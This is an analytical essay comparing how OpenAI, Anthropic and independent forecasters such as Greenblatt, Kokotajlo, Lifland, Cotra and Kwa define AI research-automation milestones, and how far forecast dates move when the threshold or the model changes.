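The same system could satisfy both phrases if a researcher chose a problem, explained what would count as a solution, and left the AI to work alone for days. But direction can also mean checking the AI's work every hour and correcting its mistakes. An AI that needs this much attention does not work by itself, yet it could still meet OpenAI's definition. This matters for interpreting the company's announcement because over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in OpenAI's own data involved at least one human intervention.

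The phrase about an intern that works by itself was a journalist's, so OpenAI's September definition does not retreat from a promise the company had made. It mostly makes the goal that OpenAI's own people had described more specific. The task length of a few days comes from Pachocki's interview in March, and "well-defined" matches the examples he gave in April. The definition is stricter than before in one respect, because it measures a task by how long it would take "a skilled researcher" instead of "a person." A task that takes a skilled researcher three days could take another person weeks.

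In October 2025 Pachocki described the intern partly as something that would speed up OpenAI's researchers, but the September definition covers only what the AI can do. An AI that finished some three-day tasks but took up three days of a researcher's time in explanations and corrections would meet the definition without speeding anyone up. OpenAI wrote in the same post that many of its staff had the impression that AI agents were meaningfully accelerating research, but it no longer included acceleration in the definition. It also dropped the heavy use of computing power and Pachocki's phrase "mostly autonomously."

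The definition also doesn't include a success rate. METR's time horizons always do, because an AI that completes half of all three-day tasks is much more useful than one that completes a tenth of them, though both can "carry out" such tasks in some sense. OpenAI therefore made the work more specific but relaxed the requirements for how independently and reliably the AI does it and what effect the work must have.

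The word "intern" suggests another standard, whether a laboratory would prefer the AI to a human intern. Asked about the goal earlier in 2026, Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, said he would choose GPT-5.6, then the company's latest announced model, over a human research intern for most tasks, according to The Information's *Nvidia’s New Hedge Against Chip Competitors?*. A laboratory could prefer an AI for its speed and price even if it couldn't finish a three-day task. It might also prefer a good intern to an AI that meets the September definition, because the intern learns the job over a summer and may come up with a project of their own. eWeek compared OpenAI's system to a parallel execution layer around human researchers, who decide what needs to be done and give each agent a bounded piece of it. That description fits the definition better than the idea of a junior colleague.

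### OpenAI's automated AI researcher

Descriptions of the goal for March 2028 vary more. In the livestream, Pachocki spoke of "a system capable of autonomously delivering on larger research projects" and of a "meaningful, fully automated AI researcher." Altman first called it "a legitimate AI researcher" and later "a true automated AI researcher." He said setting and defining this goal was more useful than looking for a definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) that would satisfy everyone. Pachocki also had doubts about AGI as a milestone, because AI systems surpass human ability on different tasks at different times.

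By March 2026, The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments* was describing the researcher as a fully automated multi-agent system. The singular "researcher" is therefore misleading, because such a system might do the work of one employee or of a whole department. The words "legitimate" and "true" set a minimum quality for the work but don't specify how much of it the system does.

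In April, Pachocki made supervision part of the difference between OpenAI's two goals, the intern and the autonomous researcher. In The Transcript Desk's edited transcript of the podcast, *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, he said that people who want to build something large with an intern still have to supervise it, because someone needs an overall vision to see which pieces fit together. An autonomous researcher would presumably supply that vision itself.

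Five months later, OpenAI wrote that it aimed to build an automated AI researcher that "can work under human supervision" to advance deep learning and alignment. At first sight this gives back to people the job that Pachocki had used to tell the two systems apart. There are two ways to read it:

- The AI needs supervision. It can carry out large projects, but people have to choose them, notice when one has gone wrong and combine the results.
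- OpenAI wants supervision. The AI could do all of this alone, but the company keeps people in charge for the sake of safety.

The second reading fits better with what OpenAI's leaders were writing at the time. In the same post, OpenAI made any further step toward recursive self-improvement conditional on its ability to preserve human control. In an essay published that weekend, Pachocki wrote that the core challenge is to automate AI research "in a way that keeps people a part of the continued improvement process." The phrase "can work under human supervision" also describes an ability, and does not imply that the AI would fail without supervisors.

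Reporting has not settled what the 2028 system would be. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, wrote that it would choose its own research questions and need less help or supervision from people in its experiments. Choosing the questions is a large step beyond the intern because it takes research taste. But "less" supervision could still be a lot, and the description was Kahn's own.

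If OpenAI announced a system in March 2028 that completed six-month projects while people picked the projects and approved the results, it would qualify as an automated AI researcher under the September 2026 wording. Whether it was "fully automated" would depend on why people still did those tasks. OpenAI could find out by letting the system choose and judge some projects itself and comparing the results. Unlike OpenAI's definition, the forecasters' definitions depend on this kind of comparison.

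OpenAI's definition of the researcher is also less detailed than its definition of the intern. The September post gives a typical task length for the intern but not for the researcher. It includes no comparison with a typical or top human researcher and sets no limit on the system's running cost.

From the start, Pachocki described the dates as internal goals around which OpenAI plans, and said of them that "we absolutely may be quite wrong." Altman thought both goals plausible but added that OpenAI had set goals before and "missed them miserably." Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, found it unclear to what extent March 2028 was a prediction rather than an ambitious target. OpenAI's leaders gave no similar warning that the descriptions of the milestones might change, but the description of the intern later changed without a change to the first deadline.

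### A country of geniuses in a datacenter

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described what he calls powerful AI in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024. The description covers far more than AI research. Redwood Research quotes these properties from it:

- Intelligence. The AI is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and create difficult codebases from scratch.
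- Access. It can use everything available to a person who works remotely, such as text, audio, video, a mouse and keyboard, and the internet. It can order materials, direct experiments and give instructions to people, with more skill than the most capable humans.
- Autonomy. It takes on tasks that last hours, days or weeks and works on them as a smart employee would, asking for clarification when necessary.
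- Numbers and speed. The computing resources that trained the AI can run millions of copies of it. Each copy takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, although the physical world or slow software may hold it up.

Amodei summed this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter." A million copies working at 10 times human speed, the low end of his range, would do as much work as 10 million people if nothing slowed them down.

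The superhuman coder of AI 2027 would provide less labor than Amodei's AI, giving a company with 500 coders the equivalent of 450,000, but it would use only 5% of the company's computing power. If Amodei's AI also ran on 5% of the resources that trained it, there would be 50,000 copies instead of a million, doing the work of 500,000 people. At the low end, then, the two milestones imply similar amounts of labor for the same share of computing power. The main difference is that Amodei's AI would be a genius in most fields, while the superhuman coder only has to code.

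Autonomy is harder to define. Greenblatt pointed out that "hours, days, or weeks" could mean the time a skilled person would need or the time the AI spends working. If it means the AI's time, one week of work at 100 times human speed would equal almost two years of human work. OpenAI avoided this ambiguity in its definition of the intern by using the number of days a skilled researcher would need.

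Anthropic changed the description slightly in March 2025, in its recommendations to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy for a national AI plan. Powerful AI now needed abilities "matching or exceeding" those of Nobel Prize winners, where Amodei had written "smarter than." The example disciplines were biology, computer science, mathematics and engineering, and no longer included writing. An AI that matched the best scientists but wrote poor fiction would come closer to meeting this version than the one in the essay, though the two are similar enough that Greenblatt treats them as one milestone.

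### From "could" to "we expect"

Anthropic's prediction changed much more in strength than in content. Redwood Research found three versions of it:

| Where | Date | Wording | End of the period named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's essay | October 2024 | "could come as early as 2026" | None, as it could also take much longer |
| Submission to the White House science office | March 2025 | "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | None |
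| Anthropic's blog post about its recommendations | March 2025 | "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" | Early 2027 |

Amodei wrote in the essay that powerful AI could come as early as 2026, but that there were ways it could take much longer. Someone who thinks powerful AI in 2026 is very unlikely can still agree with that. Even Greenblatt, who gave about a 6% chance that it would exist by early 2027, could have agreed. The blog post attributed a much stronger claim to the essay by using the words "we expect", which normally mean that the speaker thinks something will probably happen.

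The submission also makes a stronger claim, that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration." Greenblatt took this to imply a high probability, maybe 80%, of powerful AI before January 2029, but noted that it would be consistent with only about a 25% chance by early 2027. Someone who read only the submission might therefore conclude that Anthropic was confident about 2028 and unsure about 2027. The blog post is less ambiguous about the earlier date.

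For his analysis, Greenblatt assumed that Anthropic meant a probability of around 50%. He read the "could" statements as claiming a substantial chance, perhaps more than 25%, and statements like "we expect" as claiming more than 50%. Assuming 50% is generous to Anthropic because forecasts at even odds should fail half the time, so the company would not be badly mistaken if the date passed without powerful AI. The assumption is also harsh, since a 25% forecast would be even less mistaken.

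Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, confirmed that something like the prediction was still the company's view in September 2025. Greenblatt knew of no one else at Anthropic, apart from Amodei, who expected powerful AI so soon, although he thought many of their colleagues expected it only somewhat later. "Anthropic's prediction" is therefore best read as the view of the company's leaders. Its staff disagree, and a survey of them might produce a later date.

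### Greenblatt's test for the prediction

"Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner" is hard to check, because Nobel Prize winners differ and no one hires them by the million. Greenblatt translated the phrase into kinds of work that powerful AI should be able to automate. On his reading, it could do all of the following:

- Fully or virtually fully automate AI R&D, in the sense he has given to full automation.
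- Do virtually all the remote work in scientific research and development at most companies or laboratories, in most relevant fields, once it had enough information about the particular workplace.
- Do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

The AI would not have to do all this work at once, since there might not be enough chips. For science, Greenblatt asks whether it could take over any single company's remote research. For office work, he guessed that there would be enough of the copies Amodei describes to do more than a quarter of the remote white-collar work in the United States, if their owners used them for that and regulation allowed it.

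Greenblatt would call the prediction clearly false if, by the start of July 2027, AIs obviously did not seem capable of any of these things. He took "early 2027" to mean the first third of the year but gave Anthropic until the end of the first half. The test is lenient if read literally, because an AI that had automated AI R&D but was still poor at biology would keep the prediction from being clearly false, though it would hardly make it true.

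He considered AI R&D the easiest of the three to judge, at least for people inside an AI company. Anthropic would presumably try to automate its own work as soon as it could, and its staff would notice. Biology laboratories and insurance offices would take longer to adopt the same AI, and someone would have to teach it how each workplace operates. If AI had not spread through such workplaces by July 2027, the reason might be slow adoption rather than a lack of ability.

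In a footnote to his analysis, Greenblatt considers a different meaning of "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner." A large company has many people who think differently, and Amodei may not have meant to credit the AI with that diversity. If progress also requires that diversity, AI could do any single job in a laboratory but could not run the laboratory without a lot of human help. Greenblatt rejects this reading because it does not fit the phrase "country of geniuses."

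The phrase supports Greenblatt's reading, but the rest of the description leaves some room for doubt. Most of the properties in Amodei's list, such as how smart the AI is, what it can use and how long it can work, describe a single AI. Only the numbers describe the whole population, and a million copies of the same model might all overlook the same idea. On the other hand, the copies could work from different information and instructions, as members of a human team do, and anything described as a country would presumably be able to run one laboratory. Greenblatt's reading seems more natural. Under the reading he rejects, however, Anthropic could be right about powerful AI in early 2027 even if human researchers remained indispensable to AI R&D.

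### What the prediction implies for 2026

Greenblatt also worked out what Anthropic should expect to see before July 2027, because that is late to learn that a prediction about transformative technology was correct. He assumed that powerful AI would finish training in March 2027 and that progress would be fairly smooth. For the intermediate steps, he compressed the AI 2027 scenario's schedule to about 60% of its length. This timeline is his reconstruction, which Anthropic has not endorsed.

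| Date | What AI can do inside the company | Speed-up of research engineers |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Most tasks that take an engineer a day | 1.8x |
| June 2026 | Most tasks that take two weeks | Almost 3x |
| September 2026 | Most tasks that take many months; with some management, the job of a junior research engineer | About 5x |
| December 2026 | All or virtually all research engineering | Not given here, as AI does the work itself |
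| February 2027 | All or virtually all AI R&D | – |
| March 2027 | Powerful AI | – |

The junior research engineer in the September 2026 row does much longer tasks than the intern OpenAI aims to have by that month, though the two roles sound similar. OpenAI's definition requires tasks of a few days, which Greenblatt's reconstruction has AI completing somewhere between March and June. By September, the AI in the reconstruction succeeds more often than not at tasks that take decent engineers many months. OpenAI could therefore meet its goal on time and still be months behind the pace that Anthropic's prediction seems to require.

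In March 2025 Amodei, one of Anthropic's leaders, made a nearer-term prediction that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. Greenblatt thought the 90% prediction had not come true by the autumn, though he called the situation somewhat complicated. He also thought that the share of code was a poor milestone. Anthropic employees were reporting that AI sped them up by only 20% to 40% even though it probably wrote most of the code they committed, so the share of code is weak evidence of how close AI is to doing the research.

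### The company milestones beside the forecasters'

The companies don't specify several of the points on which definitions can differ, so their milestones can be placed only approximately among the forecasters'.

| | Automated research intern | Automated AI researcher | Powerful AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of tasks | Well-defined research tasks | Research on deep learning and alignment | Most intellectual fields |
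| Role left to humans | Direction | Supervision, needed or merely wanted | Clarifying the task when the AI asks |
| Standard of comparison | A skilled researcher's work of a few days | A "legitimate" researcher | Nobel Prize winners |
| Cost and speed | No requirement since September 2026 | Not stated | Millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed |
| Approximate place | Before the automated coder | Between the automated coder and full automation | Beyond full automation, close to TED-AI |

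The intern is well short of an automated coder. Kokotajlo thinks an automated coder needs a one-year time horizon, which is far shorter than Lifland's estimate but still roughly 80 times as long as a three-day task. The intern does cover more kinds of work, because OpenAI's definition includes research tasks of any well-defined type. On Epoch AI's scale of automation it would be at level 3 or 4, depending on how closely people have to direct it.

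Of these milestones, the automated AI researcher has the widest range of possible positions relative to the others. If it carries out large projects that people choose and put together, people still supply most of the research taste, and the milestone is not far beyond an automated coder. If "fully automated" means that research would continue at about the same pace without people, the milestone is close to Greenblatt's or Cotra's version of full automation. OpenAI's leaders have not said that it must match the best human researchers, so in either case it could fall short of a superhuman AI researcher.

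How OpenAI's goal compares with Kokotajlo's April forecast of an automated coder in mid-2028 depends on the reading. On the weaker reading, OpenAI aims to reach something slightly harder than an automated coder a few months before he expected the coder, which is a modest difference between a company's target and a median forecast. On the stronger reading, OpenAI aims to automate all of AI research before Kokotajlo expected AI to replace programmers.

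Greenblatt takes powerful AI to include full automation of AI R&D. He placed it halfway between two milestones from AI 2027, the superhuman AI researcher and the superhuman remote worker, an AI that surpasses people at remote work in general. This placement is rough because the 2025 definition of a superhuman AI researcher required it to work 30 times as fast as the best human. An AI at the bottom of Amodei's range, at 10 times human speed, would not meet that requirement, however intelligent it was.

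TED-AI is perhaps a closer match, because its threshold of 95% of US remote jobs is close to the "vast majority" in Greenblatt's reading of powerful AI. But he expected powerful AI to have the capacity for more than a quarter of remote white-collar work, while TED-AI only has to be able to do 10% of remote jobs at once.

The two companies disagree by more than their dates suggest. Anthropic's blog post gave a date about a year before OpenAI's deadline for its automated AI researcher, and for a milestone that is harder on any reading of OpenAI's goal. If Anthropic's leaders were right, AI would be able to do all of AI R&D and most other remote work about a year before OpenAI hoped to have an automated researcher that works under supervision.

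## How far a forecast moves when the threshold moves

When two forecasters give different dates for different milestones, a forecasting model can show how much of the difference comes from the milestones, because its user can change the threshold and keep every other assumption fixed. Thomas Kwa has published a model simple enough for a reader to do this by hand, and so has Daniel Kokotajlo's group.

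### From 90% to 99% of AI R&D

Kwa's model, which METR published in February 2026, has eight parameters, against 33 in the AI Futures Model that Kokotajlo's group uses. Research output R depends on labor and computing power, and by Amdahl's law the effective supply of labor grows as AIs take over tasks. Two more equations connect research output to automation:

growth rate of S = R / S^β

ln(f/(1 − f)) = v × ln(C × S / E)

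S is the efficiency of AI software and C is computing power. Their product, C × S, is effective compute, which grows when a company buys more chips or makes better use of the ones it has. The exponent β sets how quickly improvements in software become harder to find. In the second equation, f is the share of AI R&D that AIs can do, E is the effective compute at which that share reaches half, and v sets how readily better AI turns into more automation. The equations form a loop in which automation adds labor, labor improves software, and better software allows more automation.

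The left side of the second equation is the logit of f. It is 0 when f is 50%, 2.2 at 90%, 4.6 at 99% and 6.9 at 99.9%, so each additional nine adds about 2.3. Kwa chose this curve because he expects each unit of progress in capabilities to automate a constant fraction of the remaining work.

Kwa estimates that AIs could do between 25% and 50% of AI R&D in January 2026, when software efficiency was growing fivefold a year. His range for 1/v is 1.5 to 4.2, so going from 50% to 73% automation takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. In simulations using values drawn from these ranges, the median date for 99% automation is in 2032. He gives it as late 2032 in one place and mid-2032 in another.

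A forecaster who required only 90% automation would expect an earlier date than one who required 99%. Going from 90% to 99% adds 2.4 to the logit, so the natural logarithm of effective compute has to rise by 2.4/v, or between 3.6 and 10.1. If software efficiency grows fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, effective compute grows 13-fold, which adds 2.56 to its logarithm each year. Going from 90% to 99% would therefore take between 1.4 and 3.9 years.

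| Step | Effective compute multiplied by | Time at 13-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 90% to 99% | 36 to 24,000 | 1.4 to 3.9 years |
| 99% to 99.9% | 32 to 16,000 | 1.4 to 3.8 years |

These intervals are calculated from Kwa's equations and ranges; he did not publish them. The same is true of the next few results, which allow for changes in the growth rate.

Automation can shorten both steps. If 1/v is 1.5 and β is 0.3, the most favorable values in Kwa's ranges, and the other parameters are in the middle of theirs, software improves faster every year. AI R&D then goes from 90% to 99% automation in about 10 months instead of 17, and from 99% to 99.9% in about 8 months.

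With every parameter in the middle of its range, the step from 90% to 99% takes roughly three and a half years, compared with 2.7 years at a constant 13-fold growth. Kwa assumes that growth in staff and computing power slows after 2029 and that software improvements become harder to find as the easy ones run out. The labor that automation adds during this step saves only a few months, too little to offset the slowdown. This middle case reaches 90% automation in early 2029 and 99% in 2032, close to Kwa's median. Lowering the threshold from 99% to 90% would therefore bring the date forward by about as much as switching from a moderate forecast to an aggressive one.

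Kwa's sensitivity analysis keeps the threshold at 99% and varies the parameters. Only β and 1/v make much difference. Raising β to 0.9, near the top of its range, moves the median to 2034, and 1/v must exceed 3.6 to move it into 2036. The balance between labor and computing power matters little because Kwa expects both to grow quickly.

### The shape of the curve near 100%

The distance between 90% and 99% depends heavily on Kwa's assumption that AIs approach full automation without ever reaching it. In the AI Futures Model, the corresponding curve for coding levels off at 105% by default. A share above 100% has no literal meaning, but this ceiling lets the curve reach 100% at a finite level of capability, where AIs can do every coding task.

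If Kwa had used a curve with this ceiling and kept his values for v and for growth, the step from 90% to 99% would take 7 to 20 months instead of 1.4 to 3.9 years. The step from 99% to 99.9% would take only one to three months. Two people who agree about how fast AI is improving could therefore still disagree about whether the choice between 99% and 99.9% matters, because they assume different curves.

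There is little evidence for either curve in this region, because no company has automated nearly that much of its research. Kwa calls the 105% figure somewhat arbitrary. On his own curve, the last tasks are very hard to automate, while in the AI Futures Model they are only slightly harder than the ones before. The exact threshold therefore matters to a forecaster who expects a few tasks to take years longer to automate than the rest, but makes little difference to one who expects the last tasks to be automated at about the same time.

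### Coding uplift as the threshold

The group's simpler model, which AI Futures Project published in August 2026, forecasts the automated coder from coding uplift. An uplift of 1x means that AI makes no difference, so uplift minus 1 is the gain from using AI. The model assumes that this gain doubles at regular intervals until it reaches the level expected of an automated coder:

months to AC = D × log₂((U_AC − 1)/(U_now − 1))

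Kokotajlo's median estimates are a present uplift of 2x, an uplift of 20x when the automated coder arrives, and a doubling time of 5 months for the gain, which is the uplift minus 1. The gain has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months.

The full AI Futures Model gives 32x instead of 20x. The group thinks the true figure is a little lower, because the full model ignores the fact that AIs can do coding tasks less efficiently than humans. Using 32x adds about 3.5 months. The table shows what happens when one of Kokotajlo's three values changes and the other two stay the same:

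| Value changed | Months to the automated coder | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | – |
| Uplift of 32x at the automated coder | 25 | 3.5 months later |
| Uplift of 10x at the automated coder | 16 | 5 months earlier |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 | 6 months earlier |
| Present uplift of 4x | 13 | 8 months earlier |
| Present uplift of 1.04x | 44 | 23 months later |

The forecast date depends more on the estimate of present uplift than on the threshold. The last row is an extreme case, since Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as roughly a lower bound. That figure comes from a METR study that found an uplift between 1.04x and 1.2x. METR considered this range too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The 4x figure comes from Anthropic's survey of its own staff, who may have overestimated their gains. The difference between these two estimates leaves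 the date uncertain by more than two and a half years, even if everyone accepts 20x as the threshold.

The doubling time also depends on Anthropic's surveys. Staff reported an uplift of 1.25x with one model and 4x with another that came out about seven months later. The gain above 1x therefore rose twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, which implies a doubling time of about two months. AI Futures Project lengthened this to 3.5 months because the second model, Claude Mythos Preview, was well above Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo then settled on 5 months, partly because he deferred to Eli Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, who thought progress was slower.

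If staff exaggerate their gains by the same proportion in every survey, the estimated doubling time is still correct. But the first figure was a median among people selected for heavy use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, while the second was a geometric mean from a later, broader survey. Some of the apparent growth could come from the change in sample and method.

A threshold stated as uplift also has to specify whose work speeds up. In a note on uplift among Anthropic's researchers, METR (2026) converts a multiplier M on coding output into an uplift in a researcher's overall productivity by raising M to the power of the share of time spent coding. If researchers spend half their time coding, producing eight times as much code makes them about 2.8 times as productive. This assumes that AI helps only with coding, which METR calls pessimistic, and the one-half share is quite uncertain.

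By the same formula, a 20x uplift in coding gives a researcher an uplift of about 4.5x, and a researcher needs a 100x uplift in coding to reach 10x. With Kokotajlo's other values, coding uplift reaches 10x in 16 months and 100x in 33. "AI makes our people ten times as productive" could therefore refer to either of two dates 17 months apart, depending on whether the people are coders or researchers. That gap is nearly five times as long as the gap between the dates for 20x and 32x.

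### Time horizon as the threshold

Before it adopted uplift, Kokotajlo's group forecast the automated coder mainly by extrapolating METR's time horizons. AI Futures Project reported that in April 2026 Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The definition of the automated coder stayed the same.

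A threefold reduction in the threshold saves 1.6 doublings, which brings the date forward by about 6 months at the 4-month doubling time Kokotajlo was using by then. In the same update, he had shortened his doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, which saves 1.5 months on every remaining doubling and outweighs the lower threshold if more than four remain. The shorter doubling time therefore moved his date more, because more than seven doublings remained. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a necessarily shorter 80% horizon, while a year of full-time work is about 2,000 hours.

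The definition of the superhuman coder specified the number of agents, their speed and their share of the computing power, but it left the required time horizon very uncertain. *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*, which described the original forecast for that milestone, put the required horizon on METR's tasks at 10 years, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. The ends of that interval are almost 14 doublings apart. If the horizon doubles every 4 months, the dates for reaching them are more than four and a half years apart.

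The same forecast put the horizon required for a superhuman coder at 10 years on an extension of METR's test suite, with people timed in METR's usual way. For tasks that come up in real work, timed by the best people with strong incentives, it required only 6 months, a twentieth as long. According to Redwood Research, Greenblatt found in spring 2026 that AIs' 50% horizons were about 20 times as long on programming tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas as on METR's suite. He thought a factor well above 100 was plausible, though he had expected only about 4.

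A twentyfold difference is 4.3 doublings, or about 17 months at Kokotajlo's pace. A forecast of "AI with a one-year time horizon" that doesn't specify the tasks can be misread by that much, and readers may also disagree about whether a one-year horizon is enough to replace a company's engineers.

All these conversions assume a constant doubling time. If each doubling comes faster than the last, as the group expects, a given change in the required horizon shifts the date less.

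### A fixed milestone in a revised model

The date of a milestone can also move by years while its definition stays exactly the same. In December 2025, AI Futures Project compared its new model with the one behind AI 2027, using the superhuman coder in both and setting every parameter to Lifland's median estimate. The old model had given January 2027 if time horizons grew faster than exponentially in effective compute, and September 2028 if they grew exponentially. The new one gave December 2031, between 3.25 and 5 years later. The group attributed the five-year difference to four kinds of change:

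| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| New parameter estimates, mostly for the growth of time horizons | 1 year |
| Less speed-up from AI before the superhuman coder arrives | 2 years |
| Slower projected growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Computing power for experiments included as an input | 1 year |

The largest delay came partly from correcting the old model's unintended assumption that software improvements never get harder to find. Under that assumption, if AI doubled research output, software efficiency would improve twice as fast forever. The old model also overestimated the uplift from AIs on the way to the superhuman coder, and a bug caused about half of the overestimate.

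Only about 0.6 of the five years came directly from observing that 80% time horizons had grown more slowly than expected. Most of the rest came from changes in how the group modeled AI research. A reader who saw only the dates could easily have concluded that AI progress had been disappointing.

By comparison, replacing the superhuman coder with the weaker automated coder seems to have made little difference. With Lifland's parameters, the new model's median for the automated coder was late 2030, about a year before its date for the superhuman coder. This gap is approximate because the automated coder date is the median of many simulations, while the superhuman coder date comes from a single run with every parameter at its median. The two definitions differ 900-fold in labor on paper, but that moves the date by only about a year in this model, whereas revising the model moved it by three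 to five years.

Journalists made the change in the group's forecasts look even larger. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) criticized several newspapers for comparing the most likely year in the old forecast with a date from a single run of the new model at median settings. The most likely year usually comes before the median, because the possibility of long delays pushes the median later. A single run at median settings can also give a noticeably different date from the median of many runs. Part of the apparent delay therefore came from comparing different statistics, not from a new definition or a change of mind.

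### One growth parameter, 21 years

The largest shift comes from one parameter of the AI Futures Model, which determines whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier or harder than the last. Kwa, writing for METR, found that changing it could move the forecast date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. He thought time horizon was too poorly defined for anyone to estimate the parameter precisely, which was one of his reasons for building a model without it.

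Kokotajlo tried a milder version of the same change. With purely exponential growth and his other parameters fixed, his date for the automated coder moved five years later, to 2034. When he also used the faster doubling time of about four months seen in recent models, the date became 2030. But he doubted that the other parameters should stay fixed. If an AI's horizon is the task length beyond which a company would do better to hire a human, an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. Anyone who prefers the exponential curve needs another definition of a horizon, and might then choose a different horizon for the automated coder.

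Kwa attributes 21 years to this parameter, more than five times the longest interval between 90% and 99% in his own model. The comparison is a little unfair, because 2028 and 2049 come from extreme settings, whereas forecasters do use thresholds of 90%, 99% and "all". But even Kokotajlo's five years are longer than the step from 90% to 99%, or the step from 99% to 99.9%, in Kwa's model at constant growth. Only a change from 90% to 99.9% could move the date further, by up to 7.7 years.

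The two kinds of difference are also related. In Kwa's model, a high value of 1/v delays 99% automation and lengthens the time between 90% and 99%. Someone who expects automation to come slowly should therefore expect a larger gap between milestones, and misunderstanding which milestone a colleague means will lead to a larger error in the date. In the fastest cases, the milestones arrive within months of each other, so the choice among them hardly affects the date.

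### Whether the assumptions hold

A model shows how large the gap between two thresholds is if its assumptions are correct, but there is little evidence from outside the model to check them. Kwa wanted to test his model on data from before 2026 but thought this was probably impossible, because the model is about the effects of automation and AI did very little AI research before 2025.

In August 2026, AI Futures Project forecast the arrival of the automated coder from time horizons, from coding uplift and from the revenue of the leading AI company, and was surprised to get similar dates from all three. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, since an error in METR's test suite would not affect a forecast based on revenue. But the same few people chose the parameters for all three methods, and they acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased toward their existing views. Lifland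 had also seen the results of the simple uplift model before he set his own values for uplift.

The revenue method also has a threshold problem, because nobody knows how much an AI company will earn when it first has an automated coder. Revenue also depends on prices, profit margins and how much computing power a company uses to serve customers, so it could reach any chosen threshold early or late for reasons unrelated to coding.

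All three methods also leave out some of the same things. Lifland gives the example of data, which the AI Futures Model assumes will improve in step with algorithms. If good training data turns out to be scarcer than assumed, every threshold could come later than the model forecasts. Brendan Halstead worried that AIs' unreliable judgment, or their failure to do what people want, might delay automated coding even after they had the technical skill for it. He therefore thought the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 was too high, and lowered it to 60%.

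Repeated measurements would help most in estimating v, the parameter that largely determines the gap between Kwa's thresholds. He suggests running several uplift studies over time, giving older models the tasks people now give newer ones, and counting how many kinds of work AI takes over each year. These would show how steeply automation is rising now, but not whether the last few percent will be as hard to automate as his curve implies.

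## What the same people answer for different milestones

When two people predict dates for two different milestones, the gap between their dates reflects differences between both the milestones and the people. When one forecaster predicts dates for several milestones at once, every date is based on the same evidence and the same general view of AI, so the gaps come from the milestones as that forecaster understands them. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt have all published forecasts of this kind.

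A person's forecasts for different milestones should be compared only if they were made at about the same time. Lifland's median for top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) was 2031 in April 2025, 2033 in July, 2035 in November and mid-2033 in April 2026. In April 2025 he expected a superhuman coder in 2030, a year before TED-AI. Comparing that coder forecast with his November TED-AI forecast would give a gap of five years, but four of those years come from his revisions to the TED-AI forecast.

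### Gaps between one person's dates

| Forecaster | Stated | Easier milestone | Harder milestone | Gap between medians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | April 2025 | Superhuman coder, 2030 | TED-AI, 2031 | 1 year |
| Greenblatt | Late 2025 | AI speeds up AI R&D as much as if staff worked 10x as fast, January 2032 | Full automation of AI R&D, January 2034 | 2 years |
| Kokotajlo | December 2025 to January 2026 | Automated coder, late 2029 | TED-AI, December 2030 | About 1 year |
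| Lifland | December 2025 to January 2026 | Automated coder, early 2032 | TED-AI, January 2035 | About 3 years |
| Cotra | Early 2026 | AI research parity, early 2030 | AI production parity, mid-2032 | About 2.5 years |
| Greenblatt | Spring 2026 | AI R&D parity, early 2031 | TED-AI, second half of 2034 | About 3.5 years |
| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Automated coder, mid-2028 | TED-AI, mid-2029 | About 1 year |
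| Lifland | April 2026 | Automated coder, mid-2030 | TED-AI, mid-2033 | About 3 years |

The April dates for TED-AI are calculated from the January ones, since Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their medians earlier by about a year and a half. The table shows what each person thought at the time. Several of these forecasts are already out of date, because Kokotajlo's group had moved to earlier dates by November 2026.

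AI Futures Project explains that Lifland got his April 2025 date for TED-AI by adding a year to his date for the superhuman coder. The gap in that row of the table is therefore an assumption about how quickly one would follow the other, not an independent estimate.

In his November 2025 analysis for Redwood Research, Greenblatt also directly estimated the wait between two milestones, allowing one to four years between the full automation of engineering at AI companies and powerful AI. The wait would be short if AIs soon went from automating engineering to automating the rest of AI R&D, and if that quickly produced AIs able to do almost anything. He thought either step might take longer. He estimated that making engineers ten times as fast might speed up AI progress by only about 70%. He therefore considered powerful AI by early 2027 less likely than not, even if AI had fully automated engineering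 by the end of 2026.

The gap between two medians overstates the typical wait between the milestones. In Lifland's forecasts from the winter of 2025–26, the medians for the automated coder and TED-AI were three years apart, but his median wait from the automated coder all the way to superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task) was only two years. Kokotajlo's median for the same wait was a year and a half.

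The odds a forecaster gives for a fixed date also depend on the definition. In her predictions for 2026, Cotra gave lower odds to harder milestones: a 10% chance of near-full automation of AI R&D by the end of the year, 5% for AI that dominates top human experts, and 2.5% for AI that could sustain itself without people.

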